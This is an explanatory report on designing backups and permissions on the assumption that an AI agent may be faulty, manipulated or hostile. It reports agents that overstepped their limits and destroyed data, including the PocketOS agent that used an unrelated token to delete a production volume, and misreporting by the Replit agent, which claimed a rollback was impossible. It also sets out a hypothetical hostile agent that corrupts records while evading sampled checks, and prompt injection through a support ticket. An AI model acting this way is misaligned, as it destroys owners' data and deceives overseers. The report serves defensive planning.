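# Should IT defenses assume that their own AI agents may turn hostile?

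## What do backup rules already assume about people, providers and software?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a command line or a cloud interface. IT departments let agents write code, manage servers and clean up storage, and some agents have already deleted data their owners needed. Should a department plan as if one of its agents might work against it, or can it rely on the model's training to keep it well behaved?

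An agent can only do what its credentials allow. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program use a system. An agent that holds the credential for a company's backup storage can empty that storage, whether it has misread an instruction or is hostile. Whether to plan for a hostile agent is a question about the IT department's threat model, which states what may go wrong, who or what may cause it, and what that cause can do.

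Alignment-based trust means relying on a model's training, and on tests of its behavior, to keep it from doing harm. An untrusted-component model is a design whose protection does not depend on the AI model behaving well. A department can use both. Security staff have long practiced defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause a loss. A well-trained model can be one of those layers, but people disagree about how strong the others have to be.

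Backups are a sensible place to start because the people who plan them already allow for an administrator who types the wrong command, a cloud provider that deletes the wrong thing and backup software with a bug in it. Most of these precautions predate AI agents.

### The 3-2-1 rule and what it leaves out

The best-known backup rule is to keep three copies of any important file, counting the working copy, on two types of media, with one copy off site. In *Data Backup Options*, a guide for the US government's computer emergency team, Ruggiero and Heckathorn (2012) took the rule from Peter Krogh's *The DAM Book*, a manual for photographers on managing digital pictures.

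Each number covers a different kind of accident. The third copy is for when the working file is gone and the first backup is unreadable. Using two types of media protects against hazards that affect only one of them. For example, head crashes affect spinning disks but not solid-state drives, and optical discs may survive a soaking that ruins tape. The off-site copy protects against fire, flood and burglary, which can destroy or remove every copy in a building.

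None of this covers who can delete the copies. A company could keep three copies on two media in two cities and still let anyone with one administrator's password erase them all. Ruggiero and Heckathorn did see part of the problem. They warned that rolling backups, which keep replacing the backup with the newest files, can silently carry corruption or malware into the copy, and that cloud customers give up most of the control over their data.

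*Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post by James L for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a company can follow the 3-2-1 rule without keeping any copy offline. It describes numerous incidents in which ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, also reached the backups because the USB drives, network drives or cloud storage holding them were online at the time. The post therefore puts an offline rule ahead of the 3-2-1 rule: at any given moment, at least one backup should be out of reach of the live systems.

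Cloud storage can't be unplugged, so James L restated the rule in terms of permissions. While the storage is idle, it should refuse connections, and the machines that write backups should hold no valid credentials. When a machine does connect, it should only be able to add new backups. Ransomware that takes over such a machine can fill the storage with junk, but it cannot overwrite existing backups.

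Version history lets the owner of a file go back to its last good state when damage has gone unnoticed for a while. Restore tests reveal backups that never worked. NCCoE's *Protecting Data from Ransomware and Other Data Loss Events*, a guide from a center within the US standards institute NIST, is for companies that run other firms' IT. It recommends rehearsing a restore and recording how long the files take to arrive, how long the systems take to rebuild, and how well the staff understand who is responsible for what. It also recommends deciding in advance how old a usable backup may be and how long recovery may take. The guide lists ransomware, hardware failure and "accidental or intentional data destruction" among the dangers, and recommends the same precautions for all of them.

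### Four losses

On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby database that had fallen behind the main one. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby, but the engineer started deleting the main server's directory by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped within a second or two, after about 300 GB had been deleted.

On paper GitLab had plenty of copies. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) goes through them:

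- The standby was no use, because the engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.
- The daily database exports did not exist. The export program was the wrong version for the database and quit with an error, and the emails reporting the error never arrived, because the receiving mail server rejected them as unsigned.
- The cloud provider's disk snapshots were switched off for the database servers, since staff assumed that the other backups were enough.
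- A snapshot for the test environment, which runs automatically once a day, was almost 24 hours old.

GitLab recovered using another snapshot, about six hours old, which an engineer had taken by hand that afternoon for an unrelated load test. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab lost everything users had entered in the database since the snapshot, which it estimated at about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code repositories and wikis were unaffected because GitLab stored them separately. GitLab had not tested the backup procedure regularly because it had made nobody responsible for doing so.

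After this, GitLab decided to focus mainly on recovery and less on stopping engineers from running dangerous commands. It reasoned that a safer delete command guards against one kind of mistake but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. This reasoning applies well beyond databases.

In May 2024, a mistake by Google Cloud caused an outage at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members and over $135 billion invested. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the outage to early 2023, when Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund and left one field blank. The system filled in a default term of one year and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google warns customers before deletions they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so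 it received no warning.

UniSuper had paid for duplication in two locations to protect against this sort of outage. The deletion removed both copies, according to a joint statement with Google that UniSuper (2024) published during the outage. Keeping a duplicate in a second location helps against a fire, but not against an instruction that covers both locations.

The two companies' accounts differ on some details. In the joint statement, they referred to two geographies and credited backups that UniSuper kept with an additional provider. Google later wrote that the deleted cloud was in a single region, across two zones, and credited backups in its own storage service in that region, along with third-party backup software. Both sets of backups may well have helped. Either way, the surviving copies were outside the subscription that the system deleted. In a review of the outage, UniSuper (2025)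 called its multi-cloud backups crucial and reported that it had restored all systems within 14 days without losing any member data.

Providers can also shut down. Tom's Hardware's *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data* describes a US public television channel that lost access to 70 years of programs when its cloud storage vendor went defunct. The channel then sued the data center where the material was physically stored.

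In December 2021, the backup software itself deleted researchers' files on Kyoto University's supercomputer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the machine, had updated a backup script that included a step to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE renamed a variable in that step to make the code easier to read, and installed the new version while the old one was still running. The computer switched to the new version partway through, when the renamed variable had no value, so the clean-up ran on the researchers' files instead of the log directory. HPE accepted "100% responsibility" in a letter translated by The Stack, a technology news site.

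The deletion went on for almost two days. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) reports the loss of about 77 TB, in some 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups. Files changed since December 3 survived, which fits a script that targeted old logs. Ten of the groups could recover their data from backup, but the university did not explain in its notices why the other four could not.

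The design of the backup may have contributed to the loss. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* explains that the second copy was periodically synchronized with the first, so a file that disappeared from the original also disappeared from the copy at the next synchronization. Ruggiero and Heckathorn had described this weakness of rolling backups nine years earlier. The university changed the system to keep deleted files for about a week and replaced the faulty part of the program with a method that involves no deletion. It also advised researchers to keep their important files on another system.

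The 3-2-1 rule addresses the fourth loss most directly. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that houses much of the South Korean government's computing. Contractors were moving lithium batteries out of the computer rooms because an earlier data center fire had shown how dangerous the batteries were there. The systems that burned included G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* puts the number of actual users at 125,000, while The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* refers to about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies. The interior ministry said that G-Drive was large, slow storage and, unlike the other systems, had no backup. One ministry had reportedly kept all its work there instead of on PCs.

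The same fire also hit systems that had backups, which makes for an unusually good comparison. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the battery fire took down 96 systems, 95 of which had backups. The data center's director, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*, reported no substantial data loss apart from G-Drive and the data from the day of the fire. Some of what officials had written on G-Drive also survived, because documents for approval and reporting were also saved in a separate system called Onnara.

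Even with the data available, it took 95 days to restore all the services. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that state auditors later put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the center's own estimate. The auditors also found that the center had never set target recovery times and so began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important systems, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore.

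### Refusing destructive requests from everyone

Nobody meant any harm in these four cases, which limited the damage. The GitLab engineer did not go on to look for the six-hour-old snapshot and delete it too, but a ransomware gang would have. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from November 2024, are meant to protect against an attacker who knows about the backups and wants to destroy them. The second, third and fourth of the five principles deal with ways to ruin a backup without deleting it.

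Principle 2 guards against lockout, in which an attacker cuts the customer off from the backups by disabling all of the customer's accounts, without touching the data. The backup service should keep another way for the customer to get in, such as a passphrase that the customer stores on paper and confirms by phone, and should reject any access policy that would leave a single account in control.

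Principle 3 is about flooding. If a store keeps only the last ten backups, ten corrupted ones in quick succession will push out every good copy. The NCSC suggests keeping backups for a fixed period rather than keeping a fixed number of them, letting the owner restore from any version, and regularly testing whether the current backups restore at all.

Principle 4 concerns encryption keys. Anyone who destroys the only key to an encrypted backup in effect destroys the backup. The remedy is to print the master key as text or a QR code and keep the printout in a safe.

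Principle 5 calls for alerts when someone attempts a mass deletion, stops the backups, or changes the retention periods, the encryption policy or the administrator accounts. The alert should go out even if the attempt fails, and by a route that still works when the customer's own systems are down. The route matters because alerts can go unread, as GitLab's error emails did.

The remaining principle, principle 1, covers deletion itself, and the NCSC suggests four methods for it. The strictest is an immutable backup, which nobody can change or delete until a date the owner fixed beforehand. A milder method is soft delete, which hides deleted data but keeps it recoverable for a set period. The customer's accounts must not be able to delete the hidden data, since an attacker may be using those accounts. Soft delete also fails if nobody is watching, because an attacker can delete everything and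 wait until the period ends and the system removes the data permanently. A service can also delay every deletion by an agreed time and raise an alert when the delay begins, but this too works only if the alert reaches someone.

The remaining method is to refuse destructive requests from all customer accounts. The NCSC says this covers both people and machines, and lists administrators, backup agents, security scanning tools and monitoring connections as examples. (A backup agent here is an ordinary program, without AI, that copies files to the store.) If the owner needs to destroy a backup early, the request has to go out of band, through a separate channel that customer and provider agreed on beforehand. An intruder who controls one system then has to break into a second, unrelated one to destroy a backup.

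The NCSC takes the power to destroy backups away from the administrator responsible for them, the backup agent that makes them and the scanner that looks for intruders. It doesn't suspect any of them in particular. It bases the restriction on the worst each account could do, so nobody has to find out first whether a particular scanner is sound, buggy or under an outsider's control.

The rule also causes little inconvenience, which probably explains why it provokes so little argument. A backup program needs to write data and a scanner needs to read it, but neither needs to delete old backups to do its work. If they lose that power, the owner has to make a phone call on the rare occasion when there is a legitimate reason to delete a backup early.

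An AI agent with an account on the backup service is one more machine identity, so the rule already covers it. This case is plausible, since UniSuper said in the same review of its outage that it was exploring how to use AI responsibly in its backup and recovery processes. For stored backups, then, defenses can treat a possibly hostile agent like the scanner, as long as it cannot also approve its own request through the second channel.

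The NCSC's rule relies on the backup provider to refuse customers' requests, so it does not cover the provider itself. UniSuper lost its private cloud because of a default value in the provider's own system, without any request from a customer account, and a refusal rule for customers would not have prevented that. A copy held offline or with another provider protects against this kind of loss, so the older advice to keep one still applies alongside the newer rule.

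### What a restored copy cannot undo

A backup restores only what someone thought to copy. On August 18, 2026, staff at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust ran prewritten instructions but left one setting unchanged, and overwrote an old maternity records system that covered 11 years. According to *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* (Heaton, 2026), the trust recovered the clinical information, including notes, observations and test results. It could not fully recover the history of who had viewed the records, and in most cases it may be unable to confirm whether a particular person ever looked at a particular file. The NCCoE guide names event logs among the key files to back up, ahead of user files and applications. Such logs might be an owner's only evidence of what an AI agent had read or changed before something went wrong.

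The larger gap is that backup rules protect stored copies, while an agent with ordinary office access can do much more than delete files. It can send an email, pay an invoice, publish a document or reconfigure a firewall. Restoring last night's files does not recall the email or return the money. It restores the old firewall settings but does not retrieve data that left the network while the firewall was open. Extra copies also slightly increase the risk to secrets, since each copy is another place they can leak from. Backups cannot undo these effects, so any protection has to work before the agent acts.

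## How does a hostile component differ from a faulty or a manipulated one?

A faulty agent causes harm by mistake. A manipulated agent works as designed but follows instructions that an outsider has managed to give it. A hostile agent chooses harmful actions itself.

"Hostile" describes what an agent does and doesn't imply malice or any other feeling. An agent might damage its owner's systems because the damage helps it finish a task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes such a case. During OpenAI's internal tests, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They were pursuing their test tasks, and no outside attacker was directing them. This case fits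 the assumption of a hostile agent better than that of a faulty or manipulated one.

### One agent, three losses

Suppose a company has an agent that maintains its databases. The agent installs updates, moves data between volumes (virtual disks) and deletes unused volumes. It also manages a live duplicate of the main database at a second site. Every night a separate program makes a backup and keeps it for 30 days in storage where no company account can delete it, as the NCSC recommends.

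A faulty agent might mistake the live volume for a test volume and delete it. Last night's backup would restore everything except today's changes. The duplicate alone would probably have been enough, since a mistake doesn't usually hit the other copies, although one did at UniSuper.

If the agent can be manipulated, an outsider might send a support ticket telling it to delete the live volume and every copy of it. The agent reads tickets as part of its job and carries out the instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Both the live volume and the duplicate are lost, because an outsider who knows about backups will target them too. The nightly backups survive because the storage blocks their deletion.

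A hostile agent might change a few records each night, without deleting any, in ways that look like routine corrections. The backup program would copy the changes. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and someone notices the problem on day 45, the oldest backup is from day 15 and already contains two weeks of damage. Every backup is then bad, even though the storage has worked correctly. Monthly copies kept for a year would have given the company a clean version, at most about a month older than the first false change. Someone would still have to work out which later changes were genuine.

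The usual backup rules hold up differently in these cases:

| Backup rule | Live volume deleted by mistake | Planted instruction to delete everything | Gradual damage to records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies, two media, one off site | Usually enough | Enough only if the agent can't reach one of the copies | Newer copies contain the damage |
| Offline or immutable copy | Helps | Helps | Helps until the last clean copy expires |
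| Refusing destructive requests | Protects the backups | Protects the backups | No effect, as the agent makes no such request |
| Long version history | Seldom needed | Seldom needed | The main protection |
| Restore tests | Show whether the backup works | Show whether the backup works | Help only if someone checks the contents |

A bug can also damage data gradually, but a hostile agent can adapt to the checks. Suppose the database has a million records and staff compare 500 of them, chosen at random, with a separate archive. If a bug has corrupted 1% of the records, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. A hostile agent could change only the ten records that matter most, and the same check would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of them. If the agent can see in advance which records staff will check, it can leave those unchanged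 and the check will find nothing.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gave faulty and hostile components their best-known names, Murphy's computer and Satan's computer. Murphy's computer goes wrong by chance, and Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, described programming it as writing software that works despite "random errors and mistakes". An intelligent opponent controls Satan's computer, and the 1995 paper describes its answers as "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

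Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages computers use to check who they are dealing with. They describe a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight while its mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card and gave the machines the key. Because the encrypted PIN was not linked to the account number, a criminal with a card-writing device was able to put someone else's account number on his own card, type in his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money.

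Random damage to a card would hardly ever have exposed this flaw, because a scratched or demagnetized card normally just fails to work. To exploit the flaw, a person has to combine a PIN they already know with another customer's valid account number.

Experts also overlook such flaws. These protocols often have no more than five messages, yet Anderson and Needham mention one published flaw that took 12 years to find and another that took 17. Needham had helped design the protocol with the 17-year flaw. A long record of normal operation is much weaker evidence about Satan's computer than about Murphy's, for which it is good evidence.

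### Two compilers

Two classic papers about compilers show how manipulation and hostility differ. A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into code a machine can run.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

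The compiler had no bug in the usual sense. Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct at first and became wrong only when Tymshare added the new permission. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy called it a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate powers that is led to use them by someone who lacks them.

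Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. The maintenance agent has the same problem as the compiler when it acts on a stranger's ticket with the company's credentials. If it could use only the rights of the person who wrote the ticket, the planted instruction would fail.

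Hardy's compiler did harm only when a user supplied the wrong file name. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award, described a compiler that needed no such prompting. Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and its C compiler was itself written in C, so each version of the compiler had to build the next. He planted a back door in stages:

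1. He changed the compiler to recognize the source code of the Unix login program and add a back door to it. Login would then accept a password that Thompson knew, as well as the user's own.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change. So he made the compiler recognize its own source code too, and insert both changes whenever someone compiled it.
3. He built this compiler, installed it and removed both changes from the source. The source code was now clean, but every new compiler built from it still contained the back door.

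Thompson chose the compiler's actions beforehand, whereas an AI agent might choose its own. This makes little difference to the machine's owner, because the harm still comes from the owner's own tool. Filtering the tool's input would reveal nothing, since the input is ordinary source code. The same code could also be written by accident or on purpose. Thompson noted that a change like the one in step 1 would be a "bug" if it were accidental, but is a "Trojan horse" because it is deliberate.

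Such attacks have also happened in practice. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions compiler viruses that affected Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. It also links to work on a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. A checker builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the outcome with the suspect compiler. If they differ, the suspect compiler contains something that isn't in its source. The method works only if the second compiler doesn't have the same back door.

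### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the system's security, and trustworthy if it will not fail. Everyone who used Thompson's compiler trusted it in this sense, but it was not trustworthy. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook, also requires that a trustworthy system do what users expect and nothing else, and that there be "some compelling basis" for believing this. Reading the source code of Thompson's compiler would have seemed to provide such a basis without actually providing one.

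In this vocabulary, the company trusts its maintenance agent with the live volume, because the agent can delete it. It doesn't trust the agent with the nightly backups, because no request from the agent's account can destroy them. Both are true however well the model behaves. Training and testing can make a model more trustworthy, or give people better grounds for thinking it is, while taking away a permission reduces how much they need to trust it.

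*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for treating the model as "untrusted", without assuming anything about whether it has harmful aims. Its requirements are the same whether a forbidden action comes from an error, an outsider or the model's own objectives. It places trust instead in the operating system, the rules about what the agent may do, and the reference monitor, a mechanism outside the agent that checks every requested action against those rules before it runs. Because the agent can send requests to these parts, they must also withstand an agent that is trying to break them, just as operating systems already have to withstand hostile programs.

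### How many machines it takes to survive a liar

Stronger assumptions about how a component can misbehave generally require stronger and more expensive defenses. In distributed computing, where several machines, called replicas, hold copies of the same data, researchers have worked out how many replicas each assumption requires. In the crash model, a failed replica stops answering. In the Byzantine model, it can do anything, including telling different machines different things or colluding with other failed replicas. The Byzantine model applies whatever the cause of the failure. Canini's university lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* lists software bugs, hardware failures and attacks as possible causes.

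In the standard settings, a system needs 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashed machines and 3f + 1 to survive f Byzantine machines. Surviving a single failure therefore requires three machines if the failure is a crash and four if it is Byzantine.

Three machines are enough to keep data available and current when one of them crashes. For example, a program saves a new account balance on all three but carries on after two confirm, because the third may have crashed. Another program that later reads the balance also waits for two replies. Any two pairs of the three machines share at least one machine, so at least one reply contains the new balance, and its version number shows that it is the latest. Two machines would not be enough. If the programs waited for both, one crash would stop them, and if they accepted either one, a reader might get the old balance from the machine that missed the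 update.

Now suppose that one of the three machines may lie, and that it is the one both pairs share. It confirms the new balance to the first program, then reports the old balance to the second. The second program's other answer comes from an honest machine that the update hasn't reached yet, so the program gets two matching answers, both out of date.

A fourth machine solves this. Each program can wait for three answers, and any two groups of three out of four machines share at least two machines. Only one machine gives false answers, so at least one of the shared machines reports the new balance. The first program also has to sign the balance cryptographically, so that the machine giving false answers can hide a newer balance but can't invent one.

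In general, if f of n machines may fail, a program can wait for at most n − f answers. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f machines. If machines only crash, one shared machine is enough, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If they can send false answers, the groups must share at least f + 1 machines to be sure of including one that answers correctly, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the limit with a story. A commander and two lieutenants must agree whether to attack, and one of the three may be a traitor. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander gave two different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying, because the messages he receives are the same in both cases. With a third lieutenant, the lieutenants can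 tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. Before the same researchers' earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people generally assumed that a system of three processors could cope if one of them was faulty.

A faulty machine can give different processors conflicting values without being hostile. In an example from Lamport and colleagues, a faulty device sends a borderline electrical signal that one processor reads as 0 and another reads as 1.

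"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also shows that three generals are enough when one of them is a traitor, provided they can sign their messages. A lieutenant can't forge the commander's order, and a commander who sends two different orders can be caught because both carry his signature. The generals must also be able to tell when a message is missing. On networks where a slow machine looks the same as a silent one, the minimum is still four, even with signatures. Designers can therefore use fewer machines if they can rule out some of the ways a traitor could mislead the others.

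None of this would protect the company's database, because the maintenance agent gives the replicas instructions and isn't one of them. Bytepawn's *A brief discussion of the Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) algorithm* makes this point about a widely taught method for tolerating machines that send false messages. If an authorized user sends a command to delete the database, the method carries it out on every replica. Extra machines protect against a bad replica, but to guard against a bad instruction the company needs limits on what the agent may ask for.

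### Machines that cheat when it pays

The Byzantine model requires a limit on how many machines may misbehave. Such a limit is hard to justify when every machine has a different owner, since every owner might gain by cheating. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore divides machines into three groups. Altruistic machines follow the rules even when that puts them at a disadvantage. Rational machines break the rules only when their owners benefit. Byzantine machines may break them for any reason, including a fault or a wish to do harm.

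They tried the model on a cooperative backup service for groups such as students in a dormitory, who would store pieces of one another's backups. The obvious way to cheat is to delete other people's data and keep the space. To prevent this, each machine signs a receipt for every piece it accepts. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt and the signed answer prove that it misbehaved, and the others expel it. Receipts last 30 days, after which the owner has to renew them. The service works as long as no more than (n − 2)/3 of the n machines are Byzantine, even if all the others are self-interested.

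The protection took extra storage and time. With ten machines, two of which might fail, each participant had to contribute 1.3 GB of storage to back up 1 GB. Agreeing on a request took just under 60 milliseconds with five machines, while PBFT took 15 milliseconds on weaker hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their use of digital signatures. The prototype was still fast enough for backups and could store 100 MB in under four minutes.

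For now, it seems right to class an AI agent as Byzantine, as Aiyer and colleagues do with any machine that pursues an unknown goal. The "rational" category looks like a useful middle assumption, since an agent told to free up disk space might delete old backups because that is the quickest way, without being hostile in any wider sense. But the method depends on knowing what each machine's owner gains and loses, and on the owner caring about expulsion. Nobody can specify an AI agent's goals that precisely, and it isn't clear that a threat of expulsion would affect an agent at all.

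### Does planning for hostility cover the other cases?

There is a simple argument that any limit that stops a hostile agent also stops a faulty or manipulated one. A hostile agent could take any action that its credentials allow, including every action that the other two might take. Anderson and Needham hoped for something similar when they suggested that experience with Satan's computer might help people program Murphy's.

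The argument is right about the effects of an agent's actions, as long as the limits hold. The guarantees in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* depend on correct rules and on enforcement that covers every route to a protected resource. Rules can be wrong in ordinary ways. For example, a rule that lets the agent delete any volume marked "unused" also lets it delete the live database if someone has given it that label.

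Planning only for hostility can also lead a department to drop simple precautions that work well against mistakes. Clear volume names, a list of what a command will delete before it runs, and a request for the agent to confirm would do little against a hostile agent, which could just confirm. They can still prevent a mistake that would otherwise destroy a day's data. Mistakes caused the losses at GitLab, UniSuper and Kyoto University.

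A bigger risk is that a department hears "hostile" and starts looking for intent. It might put most of its effort into searching the agent's messages for signs of deception. A faulty agent gives no such signs, and a manipulated one may not either, since it may be treating the planted text as a normal request. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. Giving an agent permission to delete every copy of a database is a blunder of this kind, and a department can fix it without knowing the agent's intentions. Similarly, in the Byzantine generals problem with four generals, the loyal ones reach the same decision even if they never find out who the traitor is.

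Intent matters more after an incident, when the department decides what to do with the agent. If the agent confused two volumes, someone can correct the labels and put it back to work. If an outsider planted an instruction, the department has to close the route the outsider used to reach the agent. If the agent chose to cause the damage, neither repair is enough, and staff also have to review its earlier work, including every change that looked like a routine correction.

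## What data have AI agents destroyed in ordinary use, and why?

Most reported harm from AI agents looks accidental. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents and checked them against their sources. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The loss of data at PocketOS in April 2026 is one of the best documented, because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts of it.

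### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing routine work in its staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

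1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It didn't report the problem. It set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. For this it needed a token that Railway would accept. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent a single deletion command. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
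5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

Crane says PocketOS didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete a database, and complains that every Railway token has full powers. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes the complaint. Customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

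A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. Still, Crane has a point, because the limits Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. So a token for managing domains in production might also have been able to delete the production volume.

When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The NCSC recommends this kind of soft delete for backups. The API had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

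Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because some were written too early. When Crane published his post on April 25, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and he had spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reported that there was no easy way to recover the data. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) still wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that some of it was permanently lost.

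Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 post by Crane confirming the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch with each other, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). The lasting damage was that rental companies spent a weekend with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

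Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" off site, whether or not a customer has asked for any. PocketOS evidently didn't know it could count on these copies, and Railway's staff had given another customer the opposite impression. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost a volume on April 13 asked for any backup from before the loss, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. PocketOS was lucky, and a department that plans its backups shouldn't have to depend on copies it doesn't know about.

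### Other reported losses

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

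*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarizes that case and one from February 2026. An agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command with an outdated copy of that file, which deleted the production database on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, along with its automatic snapshots. The owner recovered the data the next day because AWS support still had an internal snapshot.

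Less is known about some losses on people's own computers and accounts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two of them. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the location of a user's home directory wrong in a command and deleted the directory. The assistant OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's Superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, OpenClaw lost that instruction when it summarized its conversation history to save space.

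Halamish and Tokarev mention a user who left Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unattended for about 40 minutes. According to the user's report on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, the agent deleted large parts of the Windows C: drive, including user profiles, applications and project files.

In the table, an asterisk marks a case that rests on one person's account.

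| Case | Task | Access the agent held | Harmful action | Backups within reach? | What restored the data | Assumption that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | A token for the whole hosting account | Deleted the live volume | Yes, except the provider's off-site copies | The provider's backups | Faulty, with a reservation explained below |
| Replit | Building an application during a code freeze | The production database | Deleted the database | No | The platform's rollback | Faulty |
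| DataTalks.Club* | Moving infrastructure | Power to remove cloud systems | Destroyed production using an outdated file | Yes, except one internal AWS snapshot | That snapshot | Faulty |
| Home directory* | Not reported | The user's files | Deleted the wrong directory | Not reported | Not reported | Faulty |
| OpenClaw emails* | Handling email, subject to approval | The mailbox | Deleted emails without approval | Not reported | Not reported | Faulty |
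| Windows drive* | Unattended coding session | The C: drive | Deleted much of the drive | Not reported | Not reported | Too little detail to tell |

Kaya and colleagues point out that at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, the agent's instructions didn't prevent the loss, and a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent could reach the owner's routine backups. The 3-2-1 rule from the start of this report would have helped PocketOS only if one of the copies had been stored where the token didn't work.

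### Why did the agents do it?

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done. It said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession and put it at the center of his post.

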